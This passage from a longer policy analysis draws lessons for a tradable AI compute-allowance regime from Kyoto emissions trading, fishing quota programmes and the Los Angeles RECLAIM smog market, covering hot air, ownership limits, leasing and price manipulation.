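Governments sold their unused allowances without an exchange or a standard contract, and they usually kept the prices secret. In late 2008, for example, Slovakia's environment ministry sold 15 million units at €5.05 each to Interblue Group, a new American company whose registered address was a lock-up garage. Interblue quickly resold them for €8 or more, making at least €45 million, according to The Slovak Spectator (2011). Transparency International's *Emission Trading Scandal in Slovakia* adds that the ministry held no tender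 and that one of Interblue's managers had previously worked at the ministry. A Swiss company of the same name later sued the ministry for €34.6 million and lost, according to TASR's *Taraba*. A state selling compute allowances would also risk accepting too little if it negotiated in private and had no market price to compare with the offer.

Canada withdrew from the treaty instead of buying units to cover its shortfall. Its government said that staying in would cost $14 billion. Morel and Shishlov estimate that Canada could have covered the shortfall of 728 million tonnes for only $70–80 million at the prices of early 2014, when hot air had made units very cheap, though its purchases would have raised prices somewhat.

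### Green investment schemes

Buyers did not want voters to think they were paying for nothing, so in almost every deal they insisted on a green investment scheme, under which the seller promised to spend the money on cutting emissions or on other environmental projects. Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues describe the purpose as protecting the climate integrity of trade in surplus units. The Czech Republic spent its money on insulating homes and replacing coal with biomass, while Lithuania set some aside for softer projects such as education and research, according to Point Carbon (2017).

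No common rules governed these schemes, so the terms depended on each contract. The Czech agreement with NEDO, a Japanese government agency, was fairly strict. According to a guideline from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the payment went into an account of the Czech environmental fund, which assessed each project against agreed criteria. NEDO then made its own assessment before the Czech ministry released any money.

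Control was weaker elsewhere. Ukraine's government accused the former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko of misusing €380 million from sales of units, which she denied, according to The Electricity Forum's *Japan still buying Ukraine carbon permits*. By 2012, some sellers told Point Carbon that prices were nearly too low to pay for credible projects.

Even an honestly run scheme might offset only part of the extra emissions. Suppose a country sells a unit for €10 and spends the money on insulation that saves a tonne for every €40. The buyer can emit one more tonne, while the insulation saves a quarter of a tonne. If the unit sells for €2, the insulation saves a twentieth of a tonne. The saving also leaves the seller with more spare units, which it can sell unless the contract requires it to cancel them.

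Perhaps more usefully, the schemes also kept most of the surplus off the market, because buyers would take only "greened" units and negotiating the terms took months. This helped keep the price well above zero for several years. States continued to use the model after Kyoto. In a contract published by FragDenStaat (2022), the Czech Republic agrees to sell Germany spare emission rights under a separate EU scheme and invest the proceeds in its New Green Savings Programme.

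### Joint implementation

Surplus countries sold more of their spare units through joint implementation, a Kyoto scheme that gave tradable credits to individual projects. If a factory in Ukraine cut its emissions by a tonne, Ukraine could issue one credit to sell abroad, but had to cancel one of its AAUs. This rule was meant to stop false credits from raising total emissions. If a project saved nothing but received 100 credits, a country with no spare units would have to cut 100 tonnes somewhere else, while a country with a surplus could cancel 100 units it didn't need without cutting emissions.

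Converting AAUs into project credits also made sense because companies in the European carbon market could use the credits but not AAUs, and the credits sold for up to 50% more (Shishlov, Bellassen and Leguet, *Joint Implementation*, 2012). By March 2015 countries had issued almost 872 million credits, nearly three times the number of AAUs that Point Carbon counted in direct sales.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined how many of these credits represented real cuts. They drew a random sample of 60 projects that reflected the mix of countries, project types and sizes. They then used published documents on each project's timing, profitability and obstacles to assess whether it would have gone ahead without the credits. They judged the claim that a project needed the credits to be implausible for 43% of the projects, which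 had produced 73% of the credits, and questionable for projects that had produced another 12% of the credits.

Kollmuss and colleagues also studied the six largest project types, which accounted for 84% of all credits. The largest type was preventing fires in Ukrainian coal waste heaps, usually by digging out the remaining coal. Almost all of these projects registered in 2012, at least four years after the work had begun. Taken together, their figures would mean that the heaps had supplied about 30% of Ukraine's coal, which the researchers considered highly unrealistic.

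The researchers concluded that joint implementation may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. About three quarters of the 872 million credits probably did not represent additional cuts, and about 95% came from countries with a large surplus, which gives roughly 620 million. The researchers acknowledge that the figure depends on their own judgement of incomplete documents. It also assumes that the buyers would otherwise have met their targets at home, but some might have bought other cheap units.

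A comparison of nitric acid plants supports the idea that a surplus makes governments careless. France, which had few units to spare, measured its plants' savings against a demanding baseline. Ukraine used the most generous baseline it could, according to Morel and Shishlov. But a surplus does not always lead to bad credits. Kollmuss and colleagues rated 70% of Poland's credits highly, although Poland had the third-largest surplus.

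Weak oversight also contributed. Host countries issued 97% of the credits under a procedure with no international review, and project owners chose and paid their own auditors. The same problem could arise in a compute agreement that let a state with spare allowances earn credits for computing that its companies had supposedly avoided.

### The original safeguards

The UNFCCC rules for Article 17 let a country trade only if it had a working registry and a national system for estimating emissions, and submitted an inventory every year. A compliance body could suspend countries that did not meet these conditions. It suspended Romania, Lithuania and Ukraine, the last for about five months from late 2011 because of problems with its emissions reports. A ban on sales is a useful penalty for a state with a surplus because the state loses revenue and nobody has to collect a fine.

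Sellers also had to keep a minimum number of units, called the commitment period reserve. This was the lower of 90% of the country's assigned amount and five times the emissions in its latest reviewed inventory. The reserve was meant to stop countries from selling units they would need later, but it did not stop them from selling hot air. Ukraine had 4.6 billion units and emitted about 390 million tonnes a year, so its reserve was 1.95 billion units rather than 4.14 billion, and it could sell about 2.65 billion.

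Ukraine held enough units to cover its emissions but ended the period in breach of the treaty because it failed to surrender them in time, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*.

A reserve based on past use would be less reliable for compute, which grows much faster than emissions. Suppose a state has 50 allowances for the year and used 10 last year. The Kyoto rule would let it sell 40. If its use then tripled to 30, it would be 20 short.

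### The Doha limits

Kyoto's rules let countries bank all unused AAUs. By the time the parties met in Doha in 2012 to settle the rules for a second period, from 2013 to 2020, the banked units could have made the new targets meaningless. Poland's opposition had kept the EU from agreeing on a position for three years (Kollmuss, 2013, *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*).

The compromise let countries bank all their unused units but restricted how they could use them. Each country had to put its banked units in a separate reserve account and could use them only if its emissions exceeded its new quota. It could buy banked units from other countries only up to 2% of its quota for the first period. Countries without a target in the second period could not sell any, which kept Russia's surplus of almost six billion units off the market.

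A further rule prevented new hot air. If a country's new quota for the eight-year period exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010, the excess went into a cancellation account. Kollmuss gives the example of a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 80% of that level. It would normally get 1,500 × 0.8 × 8 = 9,600 units. If it emitted an average of 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2010, it could use only 8,000 units, and the other 1,600 would be cancelled. If it then emitted 1,100 tonnes a year, or 8,800 in all, it would have to buy 800 units. It could not use its old surplus instead, because that surplus could cover only emissions above 9,600 tonnes.

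Kollmuss reports that the second period would have had a surplus of about 2.7 billion units without this rule and a shortage of about 2.2 billion with it. Most of the change came from Ukraine, whose target of 24% below 1990 levels would have allowed it to emit 81% more than it did in 2008–2010.

Ukraine added a footnote to the decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), that calls its surplus "legitimately acquired sovereign property" and rejects any cancellation or limit. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also threatened to leave the second period. Japan, Australia, Norway and three other countries declared that they would not buy banked units, and EU law already barred their use towards the EU's own targets, so even units that a country could legally sell had few possible buyers.

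### Hot air in a compute market

A compute agreement could create hot air without an economic collapse. If it based quotas on population, for example, states with few chips or little electricity would receive more than they could use. Suppose a cap of 100 units gives states A and B 50 each. A wants to use 80, and B can use only 10. Without trade, A uses 50 and B uses 10, for a total of 60. If B sells A 30 allowances, A uses 80 and the total rises to 90, which is still within the cap, and B has 10 allowances left.

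A and B would also have used 90 without an agreement, so its only effect that year would be that A paid B. This is close to what happened under Kyoto, where the quotas added up to more than the countries would have emitted anyway.

A defender of such sales can reply that B has accepted a limit in return. B uses little now, but the agreement holds its future use to 50 units unless it buys more. If B's capacity grew 3.3 times a year, Emberson's estimate of the recent global rate, B could use all 50 after about 16 months. From then on A and B would want at least 130 units between them, and the cap would bind. A surplus may also be necessary to get an agreement at all. Once the United States had withdrawn, the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without Russia, and a quota with no room for sales would have given Russia less reason to ratify.

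This is a good argument for paying B, but it does not show that the payment should come from a sale that raises total use. If experts consider the cap of 100 safe, use of 90 does no harm. If the negotiators chose 100 only because B demanded a large quota, the extra 30 units do harm.

To compare remedies, suppose A and B are two groups of states, with many competing buyers and sellers. If A already uses q units, one more is worth 80 − q to it. B needs 10 units and will not give them up. Allowances expire at the end of the year.

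| Rule | Units sold | Total use | Price | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 60 | – | 0 |
| Free trade | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B may sell at most 10 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 200 |
| A may buy at most 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| B's quota cut to 10 | 0 | 60 | – | 0 |
| Cap cut to 60, with 43 for A and 17 for B | 7 | 60 | 30 | 210 |

Making allowances expire at the end of the year does not solve the problem by itself. B can no longer save its 10 leftover allowances for later years, but A still uses 80 units. Sellers would also accept any price rather than let their allowances expire, and because they have 40 to spare and buyers want only 30, the price falls to zero. If A and B were single states, B could bargain for part of the 450 that the 30 units are worth to A, but together they would still use 90 units.

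A limit on sales does better on both counts. Scarcity raises the price, so B earns 200, and total use rises by only 10. The limit has to apply to sellers. If it applies to buyers, as the 2% rule at Doha did, sellers with 40 spare allowances compete to sell only 10, and the price again falls to zero.

Cutting B's quota to its recent use, as the Doha rule did for new quotas, would remove both the extra use and the payment. It would also be much harsher for compute than for emissions. States that had built data centres early would keep large quotas, while a state that had barely begun to build would have to buy allowances for almost all its growth. Few states in that position would have any reason to join.

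Only the tighter cap in the last row preserves the payment to B without increasing total use. B receives 7 more allowances than it needs and sells them for 210, while total use stays at 60. But A ends up with the same 50 units it would have had under the original quotas and has to pay for 7 of them. A would accept this only if it valued the lower total, or B's promise to limit its future growth, at more than the 210 it pays. Paying B directly from a common fund would have the same effect, but legislators might approve a quota more readily than a yearly transfer to another state.

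If State A refuses a tighter cap, a limit on sales is the next best choice. Leasing its allowances would suit State B better than selling them permanently, because it may soon need them. States should settle these limits before they issue any quotas. When they tried at Doha to restrict Kyoto units that countries already held, the holders treated the change as an attack on their property.

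## Fishing quotas and the concentration of ownership

Fisheries give better evidence than Kyoto units of who ends up owning quotas. Many fishing quotas have no end date, and some have been tradable for more than thirty years, whereas Kyoto units covered a few years at a time.

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) entitles its holder to a percentage of a fishery's total allowable catch, the limit that managers set each year. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of American programmes, gives an example. Ten fishermen each hold 10% of a 10,000-pound limit, so each may land 1,000 pounds. If managers cut the limit to 5,000 pounds the next year, each may land 500. In many programmes, holders can sell their percentage permanently or lease out the pounds they may land in a given year.

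One advantage of setting compute quotas as percentages of the cap is that an authority that needed to lower the cap as software improved could do so without renegotiating each holder's share.

### The race to fish

If managers limit only the total catch, they close the season when the fleet reaches the limit, so every crew races to catch as much as it can before then. By the early 1990s this race had cut the Alaska halibut season to a few days in some areas. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski report in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program* that crews took risks and lost gear, the fleet sometimes overshot the limit, and processors froze a glut of fish that sold for less. After individual transferable quotas (ITQs) began in 1995, the season grew to more than eight months, and a fisherman with 1,000 pounds of quota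 could land it in March or August.

If the authority capped total compute without dividing it among companies, they would rush in the same way to use as much as possible before the total ran out. Individual allowances would prevent that rush, but AI companies would still race to be first, because an allowance does not guarantee a share of the rewards for winning.

Suppose companies A and B each receive 50 units a year, and a breakthrough takes 100 units. If both use their allowances evenly, they finish together after 24 months. If A buys 25 units a year from B, A finishes after 16 months and B after 48. The more A values finishing first, the more it will pay for B's units, so the companies can still race by buying allowances.

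A ban on trade would not end the race either. If A has enough chips to use a whole year's allowances in January, A finishes in the second January, after 13 months. B then has a reason to buy more chips too. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe similar waste in *Slowing the race to fish*, where racing fishermen spend too much on boats. The authority could issue allowances monthly to stop companies from using them all at once, but companies would still compete on software.

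### Evidence that quotas help

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) provides the best-known evidence on fish stocks. It covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 used some form of individual transferable quota (ITQ). It counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch up to then. By that measure, about 27% of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among ITQ fisheries was about half the rate among the rest.

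Governments might have introduced ITQs mainly where fish were already plentiful, so the researchers compared ITQ fisheries with others in similar ecosystems or with similar species, and also looked at changes within each fishery. In a first regression, they estimated that ITQs reduced the chance of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. With a model that separated out the effect of time, they estimated a reduction of about 7 points, plus roughly another half point for each year under ITQs. Collapse was spreading elsewhere at about half a point a year, so ITQs appeared to halt the decline.

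Costello and colleagues acknowledge that catch is a poor substitute for a count of fish, because a strict limit lowers the catch even while the stock recovers. ITQs divide up a scientifically set catch limit, which many of the other fisheries may have lacked, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of tradable shares from the effect of a limit. Spiegel and colleagues argue that the limit matters more for conservation than how managers divide it. They report that discards of unwanted fish fell by an average of 31% within five years under catch shares, the broader American term that includes ITQs, but that the total mass of fish changed little.

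The evidence that quotas slow the race to fish is stronger. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that catch shares lengthened the season on average. The sample covered 39 fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). Sea Grant's *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”* (2017) cites exceptions in fisheries where boats catch several species as a reason for further work. Some crews hurried to catch the minor species to leave more time for the valuable ones. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith measured only the timing of the catch, so their study does not show that fish became more plentiful or that fishermen shared the gains fairly.

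For compute, this evidence suggests that most of the reduction in harm would come from the cap, while tradable shares would make the cap cheaper to comply with. The exceptions suggest that companies might compete harder for whatever the quotas didn't cover, such as data or skilled researchers.

Fish left in the sea breed, so ITQ holders who support a low limit today can expect a larger catch later. Compute quotas would largely lack this benefit, because leaving compute unused does not increase the supply later. Holders would have some interest in preventing a disaster that might lead governments to cut the cap, but a company with 10% of the allowances would bear only 10% of the loss from such a cut.

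### Who leaves and who gains

A smaller fleet is not necessarily a sign of harm. Suppose 100 boats can each catch 10 tonnes a year and the limit is 300 tonnes. Thirty boats could catch the full amount. If each boat costs 5 a year to maintain, retiring the other 70 would save 350 a year without reducing the catch. Trading is supposed to produce this kind of efficiency gain.

If three companies bought all the quota, however, they might have enough market control to push down wages or raise the price of fish, and the saving of 350 would not justify that. The crews of the 70 boats would lose their work whether three companies or thirty owned the quota. Boat owners can sell their quota when they leave, but crews usually have none to sell, because most governments give it to owners with a record of catches.

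Alaska tried to get the efficiency gain while limiting the other two effects. Its rules cap both the quota one person can hold and the amount one vessel can land. They also assign quota to boat classes based on length, restrict its movement between classes, and require most new buyers to have worked 150 days as crew. From 1995 to 2014, the number of halibut boats fell by 73%, while the number of quota holders fell by 44%. The number of holders per boat roughly doubled because many holders pooled their quota on fewer boats. Many holdings were small at the start of the program. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* records that in November 1995 about 57% of holders together had less than 11% of the quota.

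The rules probably helped preserve small boats. Boats under 35 feet made up 38% of the halibut fleet before ITQs and an average of 35% afterwards. But the restrictions on trade reduced the fishery's net earnings by an estimated 25%. Several thousand crew jobs probably disappeared as well. Szymkowiak and colleagues report that the remaining crew generally earned more and felt safer, though they had less bargaining power. The researchers had no comparison group, so they do not attribute all of these changes to the quotas.

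The surf clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast, the first American fishery to use ITQs, had no ownership limit when trading began in 1990. Its fleet shrank from 128 boats that year to 59 in 1992. A few companies that both caught and processed clams already dominated the fishery before trading began, so ITQs did not create all of its concentration. A federal study in 2009 found that ownership of surf clam quota was only mildly concentrated. It also found that use of the quota was highly concentrated because large companies leased quota from others, which an ownership limit alone would not have prevented.

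### Iceland

Iceland extended ITQs to almost all its fisheries in 1990, giving most of the quota free to boat owners according to their past catches. The ten largest companies held roughly a quarter of the quota in the early 1990s and about half by the 2010s. The law now limits any one company, together with companies connected to it, to 12% of the quota's total value.

Two fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, challenged the original allocation. They had been leasing quota from other holders, and in 2001 they deliberately fished without any and reported themselves. After Icelandic courts fined them, they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In October 2007 the committee found that the system discriminated against them. Most members accepted that Iceland could favour established fishermen when it first introduced quotas, but objected to letting those fishermen sell or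 lease a public resource indefinitely while newcomers paid them for it.

The UN Human Rights Committee recommended compensation and a review of the system, according to its *Follow up of the Human Rights Committee on Individual Communications* (2008). The committee's views are not binding, and Iceland kept its ITQs. Inter Press Service quoted a warning that the system would be "in chaos" if Iceland's Supreme Court acquitted the two men. Quota had first been given away and then sold for decades, so a successful challenge would also have hurt companies that had paid full price for it.

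Iceland tries to recover some of the value of its fisheries for the public through an annual fishing fee. Many companies sell fish to their own processing plants, and the fee partly depended on the prices they reported for those sales. In July 2025 parliament voted to use market prices instead, including Norwegian prices for some species, which raised the fee sharply. The opposition and the fishing industry fought the change, and the speaker had to cut off one of the longest debates in the parliament's history. Internal prices would also make it difficult to set a fee on compute quotas, since a company like Google supplies computing power to its own AI laboratory and could choose the price.

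A government could avoid much of this trouble by issuing compute shares for, say, five years and then auctioning them again. American law describes fishing quotas as privileges, not property, but Spiegel and colleagues find that holders often treat them as property. Holders would find it harder to dispute an expiry date written into the original rules.

### Owners who no longer fish

Leasing can be useful because it lets a fisherman with a broken engine earn something from the year's quota, and lets another fill a half-empty boat. But it also lets people keep their quota after they stop fishing and collect rent from those who still fish.

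British Columbia, whose halibut fishery has used individual quotas since the early 1990s, places few restrictions on who can own or lease quota. ICSF (2021), an organisation that supports small-scale fishers, reports that leases for halibut and sablefish consistently cost at least 70% of what the catch sells for. Fishers who lease quota must cover fuel, bait, the crew and the boat with the remaining 30% or less. In Alaska, Szymkowiak and colleagues found rates of 51–56% in the few leases for which holders reported a figure.

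Pinkerton and Edwards (2009), in *The elephant in the room*, argued that such leases undermine the economic case for ITQs. In theory, quota goes to whoever can fish at the lowest cost. According to FishSec's *ITQs not always profitable, study shows* (2009), Pinkerton and Edwards found that owning quota received for free in the original allocation often mattered more than having low costs.

For example, suppose a unit of fish sells for 100, catching it costs 25, and leasing the quota for it costs 70. A boat costs 1,500 a year whether it fishes or not. An established fisherman who received quota for 50 units free earns 2,250 by fishing them (50 × 75 − 1,500). Leasing quota for another 50 units adds 5 per unit, bringing the total to 2,500. An equally skilled newcomer with a similar boat who leases quota for all 100 units loses 1,000 (100 × 5 − 1,500). Even if the newcomer could catch each unit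 for 20, they would still lose 500.

The established fisherman could also stay ashore and lease out the 50 free units for 3,500. While the boat still costs 1,500, that leaves only 2,000, which is less than fishing would bring in. Once the boat wears out and there is nothing more to pay, leasing out the quota is the better choice. An economist would reply that this is as it should be if others can land the fish more cheaply, and that rents will fall if too few people want to lease quota. But rents can stay high for a long time while enough boat owners have free quota of their own and need only a little extra.

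The amount of quota leasing is disputed. Turris (2010), in *A rejoinder to E. Pinkerton et al., the elephant in the room*, questioned the claim that "armchair fishermen" were leasing out 79% of the halibut catch limit. Pinkerton and Edwards (2010) replied in *Ignoring market failure in quota leasing?* that leasing was unregulated and partly unrecorded. Without full records, it is hard to tell who is right. A compute registry should therefore record leases and their prices as well as sales.

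Alaska requires most quota holders to be on board when a crew catches their fish, but it exempted the people who first received quota. They could hire skippers, even to catch quota they bought later. Hired skippers landed 13% of the halibut in 1995, 46% in 2010 and 38% in 2014. Some later buyers reportedly obey the rule as "walk-ons", who make the trip but do no fishing.

A similar rule for compute would let only companies that develop AI hold allowances. It would keep out investment funds that wanted to buy allowances and lease them to developers. But a fund could set up a company that trained a few small models and leased out the rest of its allowances. To prevent this, the authority would have to limit the share of its allowances that each company could lease out.

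### How concentrated compute already is

Most fisheries had hundreds or thousands of participants when quota trading began, but a few companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

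The largest owners of computing power are not always its largest users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer used in December 2025. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the total, the shares were roughly as follows.

| | Share of world compute owned | Share used for AI development and services |
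|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 8% (Google DeepMind) |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 9% |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 6% |

A free allocation based on ownership would therefore give Google a very large quota and OpenAI practically nothing. OpenAI would have to lease allowances as well as chips, which would put it in the position of a British Columbia fisherman without quota. An allocation based on use would give OpenAI the allowances, and cloud companies would need customers with allowances before they could rent out their chips. Because the allowances would be extremely valuable, cloud companies and developers would fight over this choice before trading began.

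A cap limited to frontier developers would start with a concentrated market, where one holder could more easily influence the price. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. For the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI), the result is about 2,200. American merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Among Alaska's sablefish factory ships, a small group by fishery standards, the highest figure was nearly 1,400.

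Consolidation would bring smaller efficiency gains for compute than for fishing. Retiring a fishing boat saves the cost of fuel, crew and repairs. Most of the cost of an AI chip is the purchase price, which the owner has already paid, so retiring the chip saves little more than electricity. Larger companies might still use compute better, but the authority could not assume so just because they bought the most allowances.

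### Limits on ownership

Fishing regulators have chosen very different ownership limits. The table applies some of these limits to compute allowances, assuming that Google starts with a 25% share.

| Limit used in | Maximum share | Fewest holders possible | Google would have to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific groundfish | 2.7% | 38 | 22.3 points |
| Iceland | 12% | 9 | 13 points |
| Northeast groundfish | 15.5% | 7 | 9.5 points |
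| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | Largest initial share, here 25% | 4 | Nothing |

A limit of 2.7% would force every leading AI company to break up its computing operations or leave them mostly idle. The Gulf of Mexico's approach would be the easiest to negotiate because nobody would have to sell, but it would let four companies acquire everything. A limit like Iceland's 12% looks more reasonable for a worldwide cap. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates use less than that today, so they could keep operating and even grow, but the large cloud companies could not own the allowances for all their chips.

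The authority could justify its limit with reasons besides market power. When a seafood company challenged the 2.7% limit, a US appeals court ruled in 2020 that regulators could also consider small boats and fishing communities. For compute, the other reasons might include the danger of a single holder carrying out a large training run.

Like the limits on Kyoto sales, an ownership limit should be in place before trading starts. Spiegel and colleagues report that many American programmes added one only after considerable consolidation. The limit also has to apply to each class of allowance. The Northeast groundfish programme limits a holder's combined share across all species but not its share of any one species, and three holders began with 36% of the quota for one stock of winter flounder. A compute scheme with only an overall limit could let one company buy most of the training allowances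 if it held few for inference.

Most importantly, the limit should apply to all the allowances a company uses, including leased ones, as the surf clam case shows. A company that owns 12% of the allowances and leases another 20% from others controls 32% of the compute for that year, but a limit on ownership would count only the 12%.

### Rules against idle holding

A company or state might buy allowances and leave them unused to keep them from a rival. Fishing regulators have a mild rule against idle quota. NOAA Fisheries' *Regulatory Impact Review and Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis For a Regulatory Amendment* (2011) analysed a plan to revoke Alaska quota that its holders had not fished or transferred at all since 1995, so a single landing in that time would have been enough to keep the quota.

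A stricter rule would be easy to evade with compute. Suppose an allowance will be worth 50 next year, but its holder will lose it unless they use this year's. The holder has no useful work to run this year, and running the chips costs 5. They will spend 5 on pointless calculations to keep an allowance worth 50. The authority could require useful work, but then it would have to judge what counted as useful.

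The rule might also defeat the purpose of the cap. Unused allowances reduce total compute, which is good if the aim is to slow dangerous development, but a state that voluntarily used only 60% of its quota would lose the rest. It would be better to let holders keep unused allowances off the market but limit how many they can hold, so that no one could deprive a rival of compute. If the authority wanted more trade, it could require holders to auction leases on idle allowances, although rival states would probably refuse.

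### Hidden common ownership

Ownership limits fail if one owner can hold quota through several companies. In British Columbia's salmon and herring fisheries, fish processors increased their control of licences between 1993 and 2012, partly through subsidiaries. *The hidden role of processors in an individual transferable quota fishery* (Edwards and Pinkerton, 2019) describes processors gaining control of the halibut fishery too. In New England, Blue Harvest, a subsidiary of a private investment firm, owned 12% of the groundfish quota in 2022, and nobody outside the company knows how much more it leased. Blue Harvest went bankrupt the next year, owing money to more than 2,200 creditors, including fishermen and local suppliers.

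Developers depend on cloud companies much as fishers depend on processors, and several cloud companies have also invested in developers that rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some of the compute it attributes to a technology company may partly belong to a data-centre builder or to investors, often through a joint venture. Use is also difficult to measure, because Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Estimates of a developer's compute can change by 10–25% depending on whether they include this use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

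The authority would need a rule for adding holdings together. Suppose the limit is 20%. Company X holds 15% of the allowances and owns 40% of company Y, which also holds 15%.

| Rule | Share counted for X | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Count Y only if X owns more than half of it | 15% | Yes |
| Count Y in proportion to X's stake | 21% | No |
| Count all of Y if X owns more than 5% | 30% | No |

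Iceland's rule is close to the first. Two companies are connected when one owns most of the other or otherwise controls it, so a large minority stake may not count. Such stakes count under the third rule, but so do many harmless ones. Large index-fund managers each own more than 5% of Amazon, Google's parent company and Microsoft, so each would count as holding a huge share of the world's compute, although they don't decide which models anyone trains.

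Proportional counting is a fair starting point, but it would miss control that comes from a contract. If X owned no shares in Y but supplied all its chips and could cancel at a month's notice, X could still influence what Y trained. The authority would therefore need to see the main supply contracts as well as the share registers, and to add Y's holdings to X's wherever a contract gave X a say over Y's use of compute.

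## The Los Angeles smog market and the manipulation of allowance prices

Regulators limit allowance holdings to stop large owners from controlling the price, but a company with few allowances can also profit from a high price. Power companies may have profited this way in 2000 in RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, which the local air regulator had opened in Los Angeles in 1994 to reduce smog. The price of the right to emit a ton of nitrogen oxides rose about tenfold that year.

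### How the price rose

RECLAIM began with about 390 facilities, including refineries, power plants and glass makers. Each allowance covered one pound of nitrogen oxides in a particular year, and holders could not save it for a later year. The regulator gave the allowances away. It let each facility base its share on its emissions in any one year from 1989 to 1992, and it planned to cut the total allocation by about 8.3% a year until 2003. To keep everyone from buying at the same deadline, it randomly assigned facilities to compliance years ending in December or June.

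The baselines were so generous that the supply of allowances was 40–60% larger than emissions in the first two years, according to EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002). The regulator's model had predicted a 1999 price of $11,257 a ton, but allowances for that year sold for an average of $1,827. At such prices, few companies installed pollution controls, and many power producers cancelled orders for control equipment. By May 1998, companies were investing in controls at about a fifth of the expected rate.

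The shrinking supply of allowances fell to the level of emissions in 1999, just before a drought in the Northwest reduced the hydropower available to California. Local generators made up the difference with older, dirtier boilers. Allowances for 2000 had sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999, and in 2000 they sold for more than $45,000. Facilities emitted 20,491 tons that year, 19% over the cap of 17,197. Two power plants produced about three quarters of the excess. New controls took 18 to 36 months to install, so companies could do little at short notice except cut production. Several closed temporarily because they could earn more by selling their allowances than by operating.

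In May 2001 the regulator took power plants out of the market, ordered them to install controls and let them pay a fee for excess emissions. Environmental groups told EPA that companies had put off investing because they expected such a rescue. A compute cap that starts loose and tightens every year would encourage companies to take the same gamble, especially if those most likely to run short of quota were the ones a government least wanted to stop.

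### Did generators push the price up?

Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, argue that some power companies wanted allowances to be expensive. California paid every company the price bid by the most expensive plant it needed. Suppose a company sells 100 megawatt-hours, of which 10 come from a Los Angeles plant that sets this price and emits two pounds per megawatt-hour. The other 90 come from plants outside the region, which need no allowances. If the allowance price rises from $10 to $20 a pound, the company pays $200 more for allowances. But it can raise the Los Angeles plant's bid by $20 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $2,000 more across all 100 megawatt-hours. This works only if no cheaper plant can replace the one in Los Angeles, and in the summer of 2000 there was little spare capacity.

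Kolstad and Wolak looked for this behaviour in 1,792 allowance trades. Companies with plants both inside and outside the region paid 21–27% more than other buyers for 2000 allowances and 25–30% more for 2001 allowances. They had paid no more than other buyers for earlier years' allowances, which were too plentiful for anyone to believe they were a serious expense.

The bids also looked suspicious. A seller that maximises its profit charges more than its costs by an amount that depends on how many sales a higher price would lose it. The researchers could therefore work backwards from the price P to the cost of the last unit:

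cost = P(1 + 1/ε)

Here ε is the percentage change in the company's sales when the price rises by 1%. If P is $100 and ε is −4, the cost is $75. Costs inferred this way rose by about a dollar for every dollar of fuel cost, as they should have, but by significantly less for every dollar of allowance cost. The generators did not seem to treat allowances as a full expense. Their Los Angeles plants also ran more, relative to a simulated competitive market, than they had in earlier years. Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive", partly because the grid operator may have required some of these plants to run so that local supply stayed reliable.

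Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, suggests a more innocent explanation for the high prices they paid. Generators in a hurry to sell expensive electricity may have been in a weak position to bargain. He also asks how a company could defend its bids to a regulator by citing allowances it had consistently overpaid for. But weak bargaining does not explain why the generators' bids responded less to allowance costs than to fuel costs.

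Scarcity probably caused most of the price rise. A premium of 20–30% is small compared with a tenfold increase, and emissions exceeded the supply of allowances. Kolstad and Wolak argue that the market was so thin that one large sale would have returned prices to their earlier level, which is hard to believe when facilities were 3,294 tons short. Manipulation may still have made the shortage worse. It would also have cost the public more than the allowance trades suggest, because companies could use a few small purchases to justify a higher price for electricity across the state.

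Something similar could happen if only some countries capped compute. A cloud company with data centres in both capped and uncapped countries might welcome expensive allowances if they raised the rental price of compute everywhere, because it would pay for allowances on only some of its chips but collect the higher rent on all of them.

### A dominant buyer or seller

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, working paper 1982, journal article 1984) sets out the standard theory of market power in allowances. In its model, one large trader faces many small ones that take the price as given. In the earlier efficiency example, one more unit is worth 120 − q to A and 80 − q to B, and each starts with 50. Here, A is the large trader and B stands for all the small ones.

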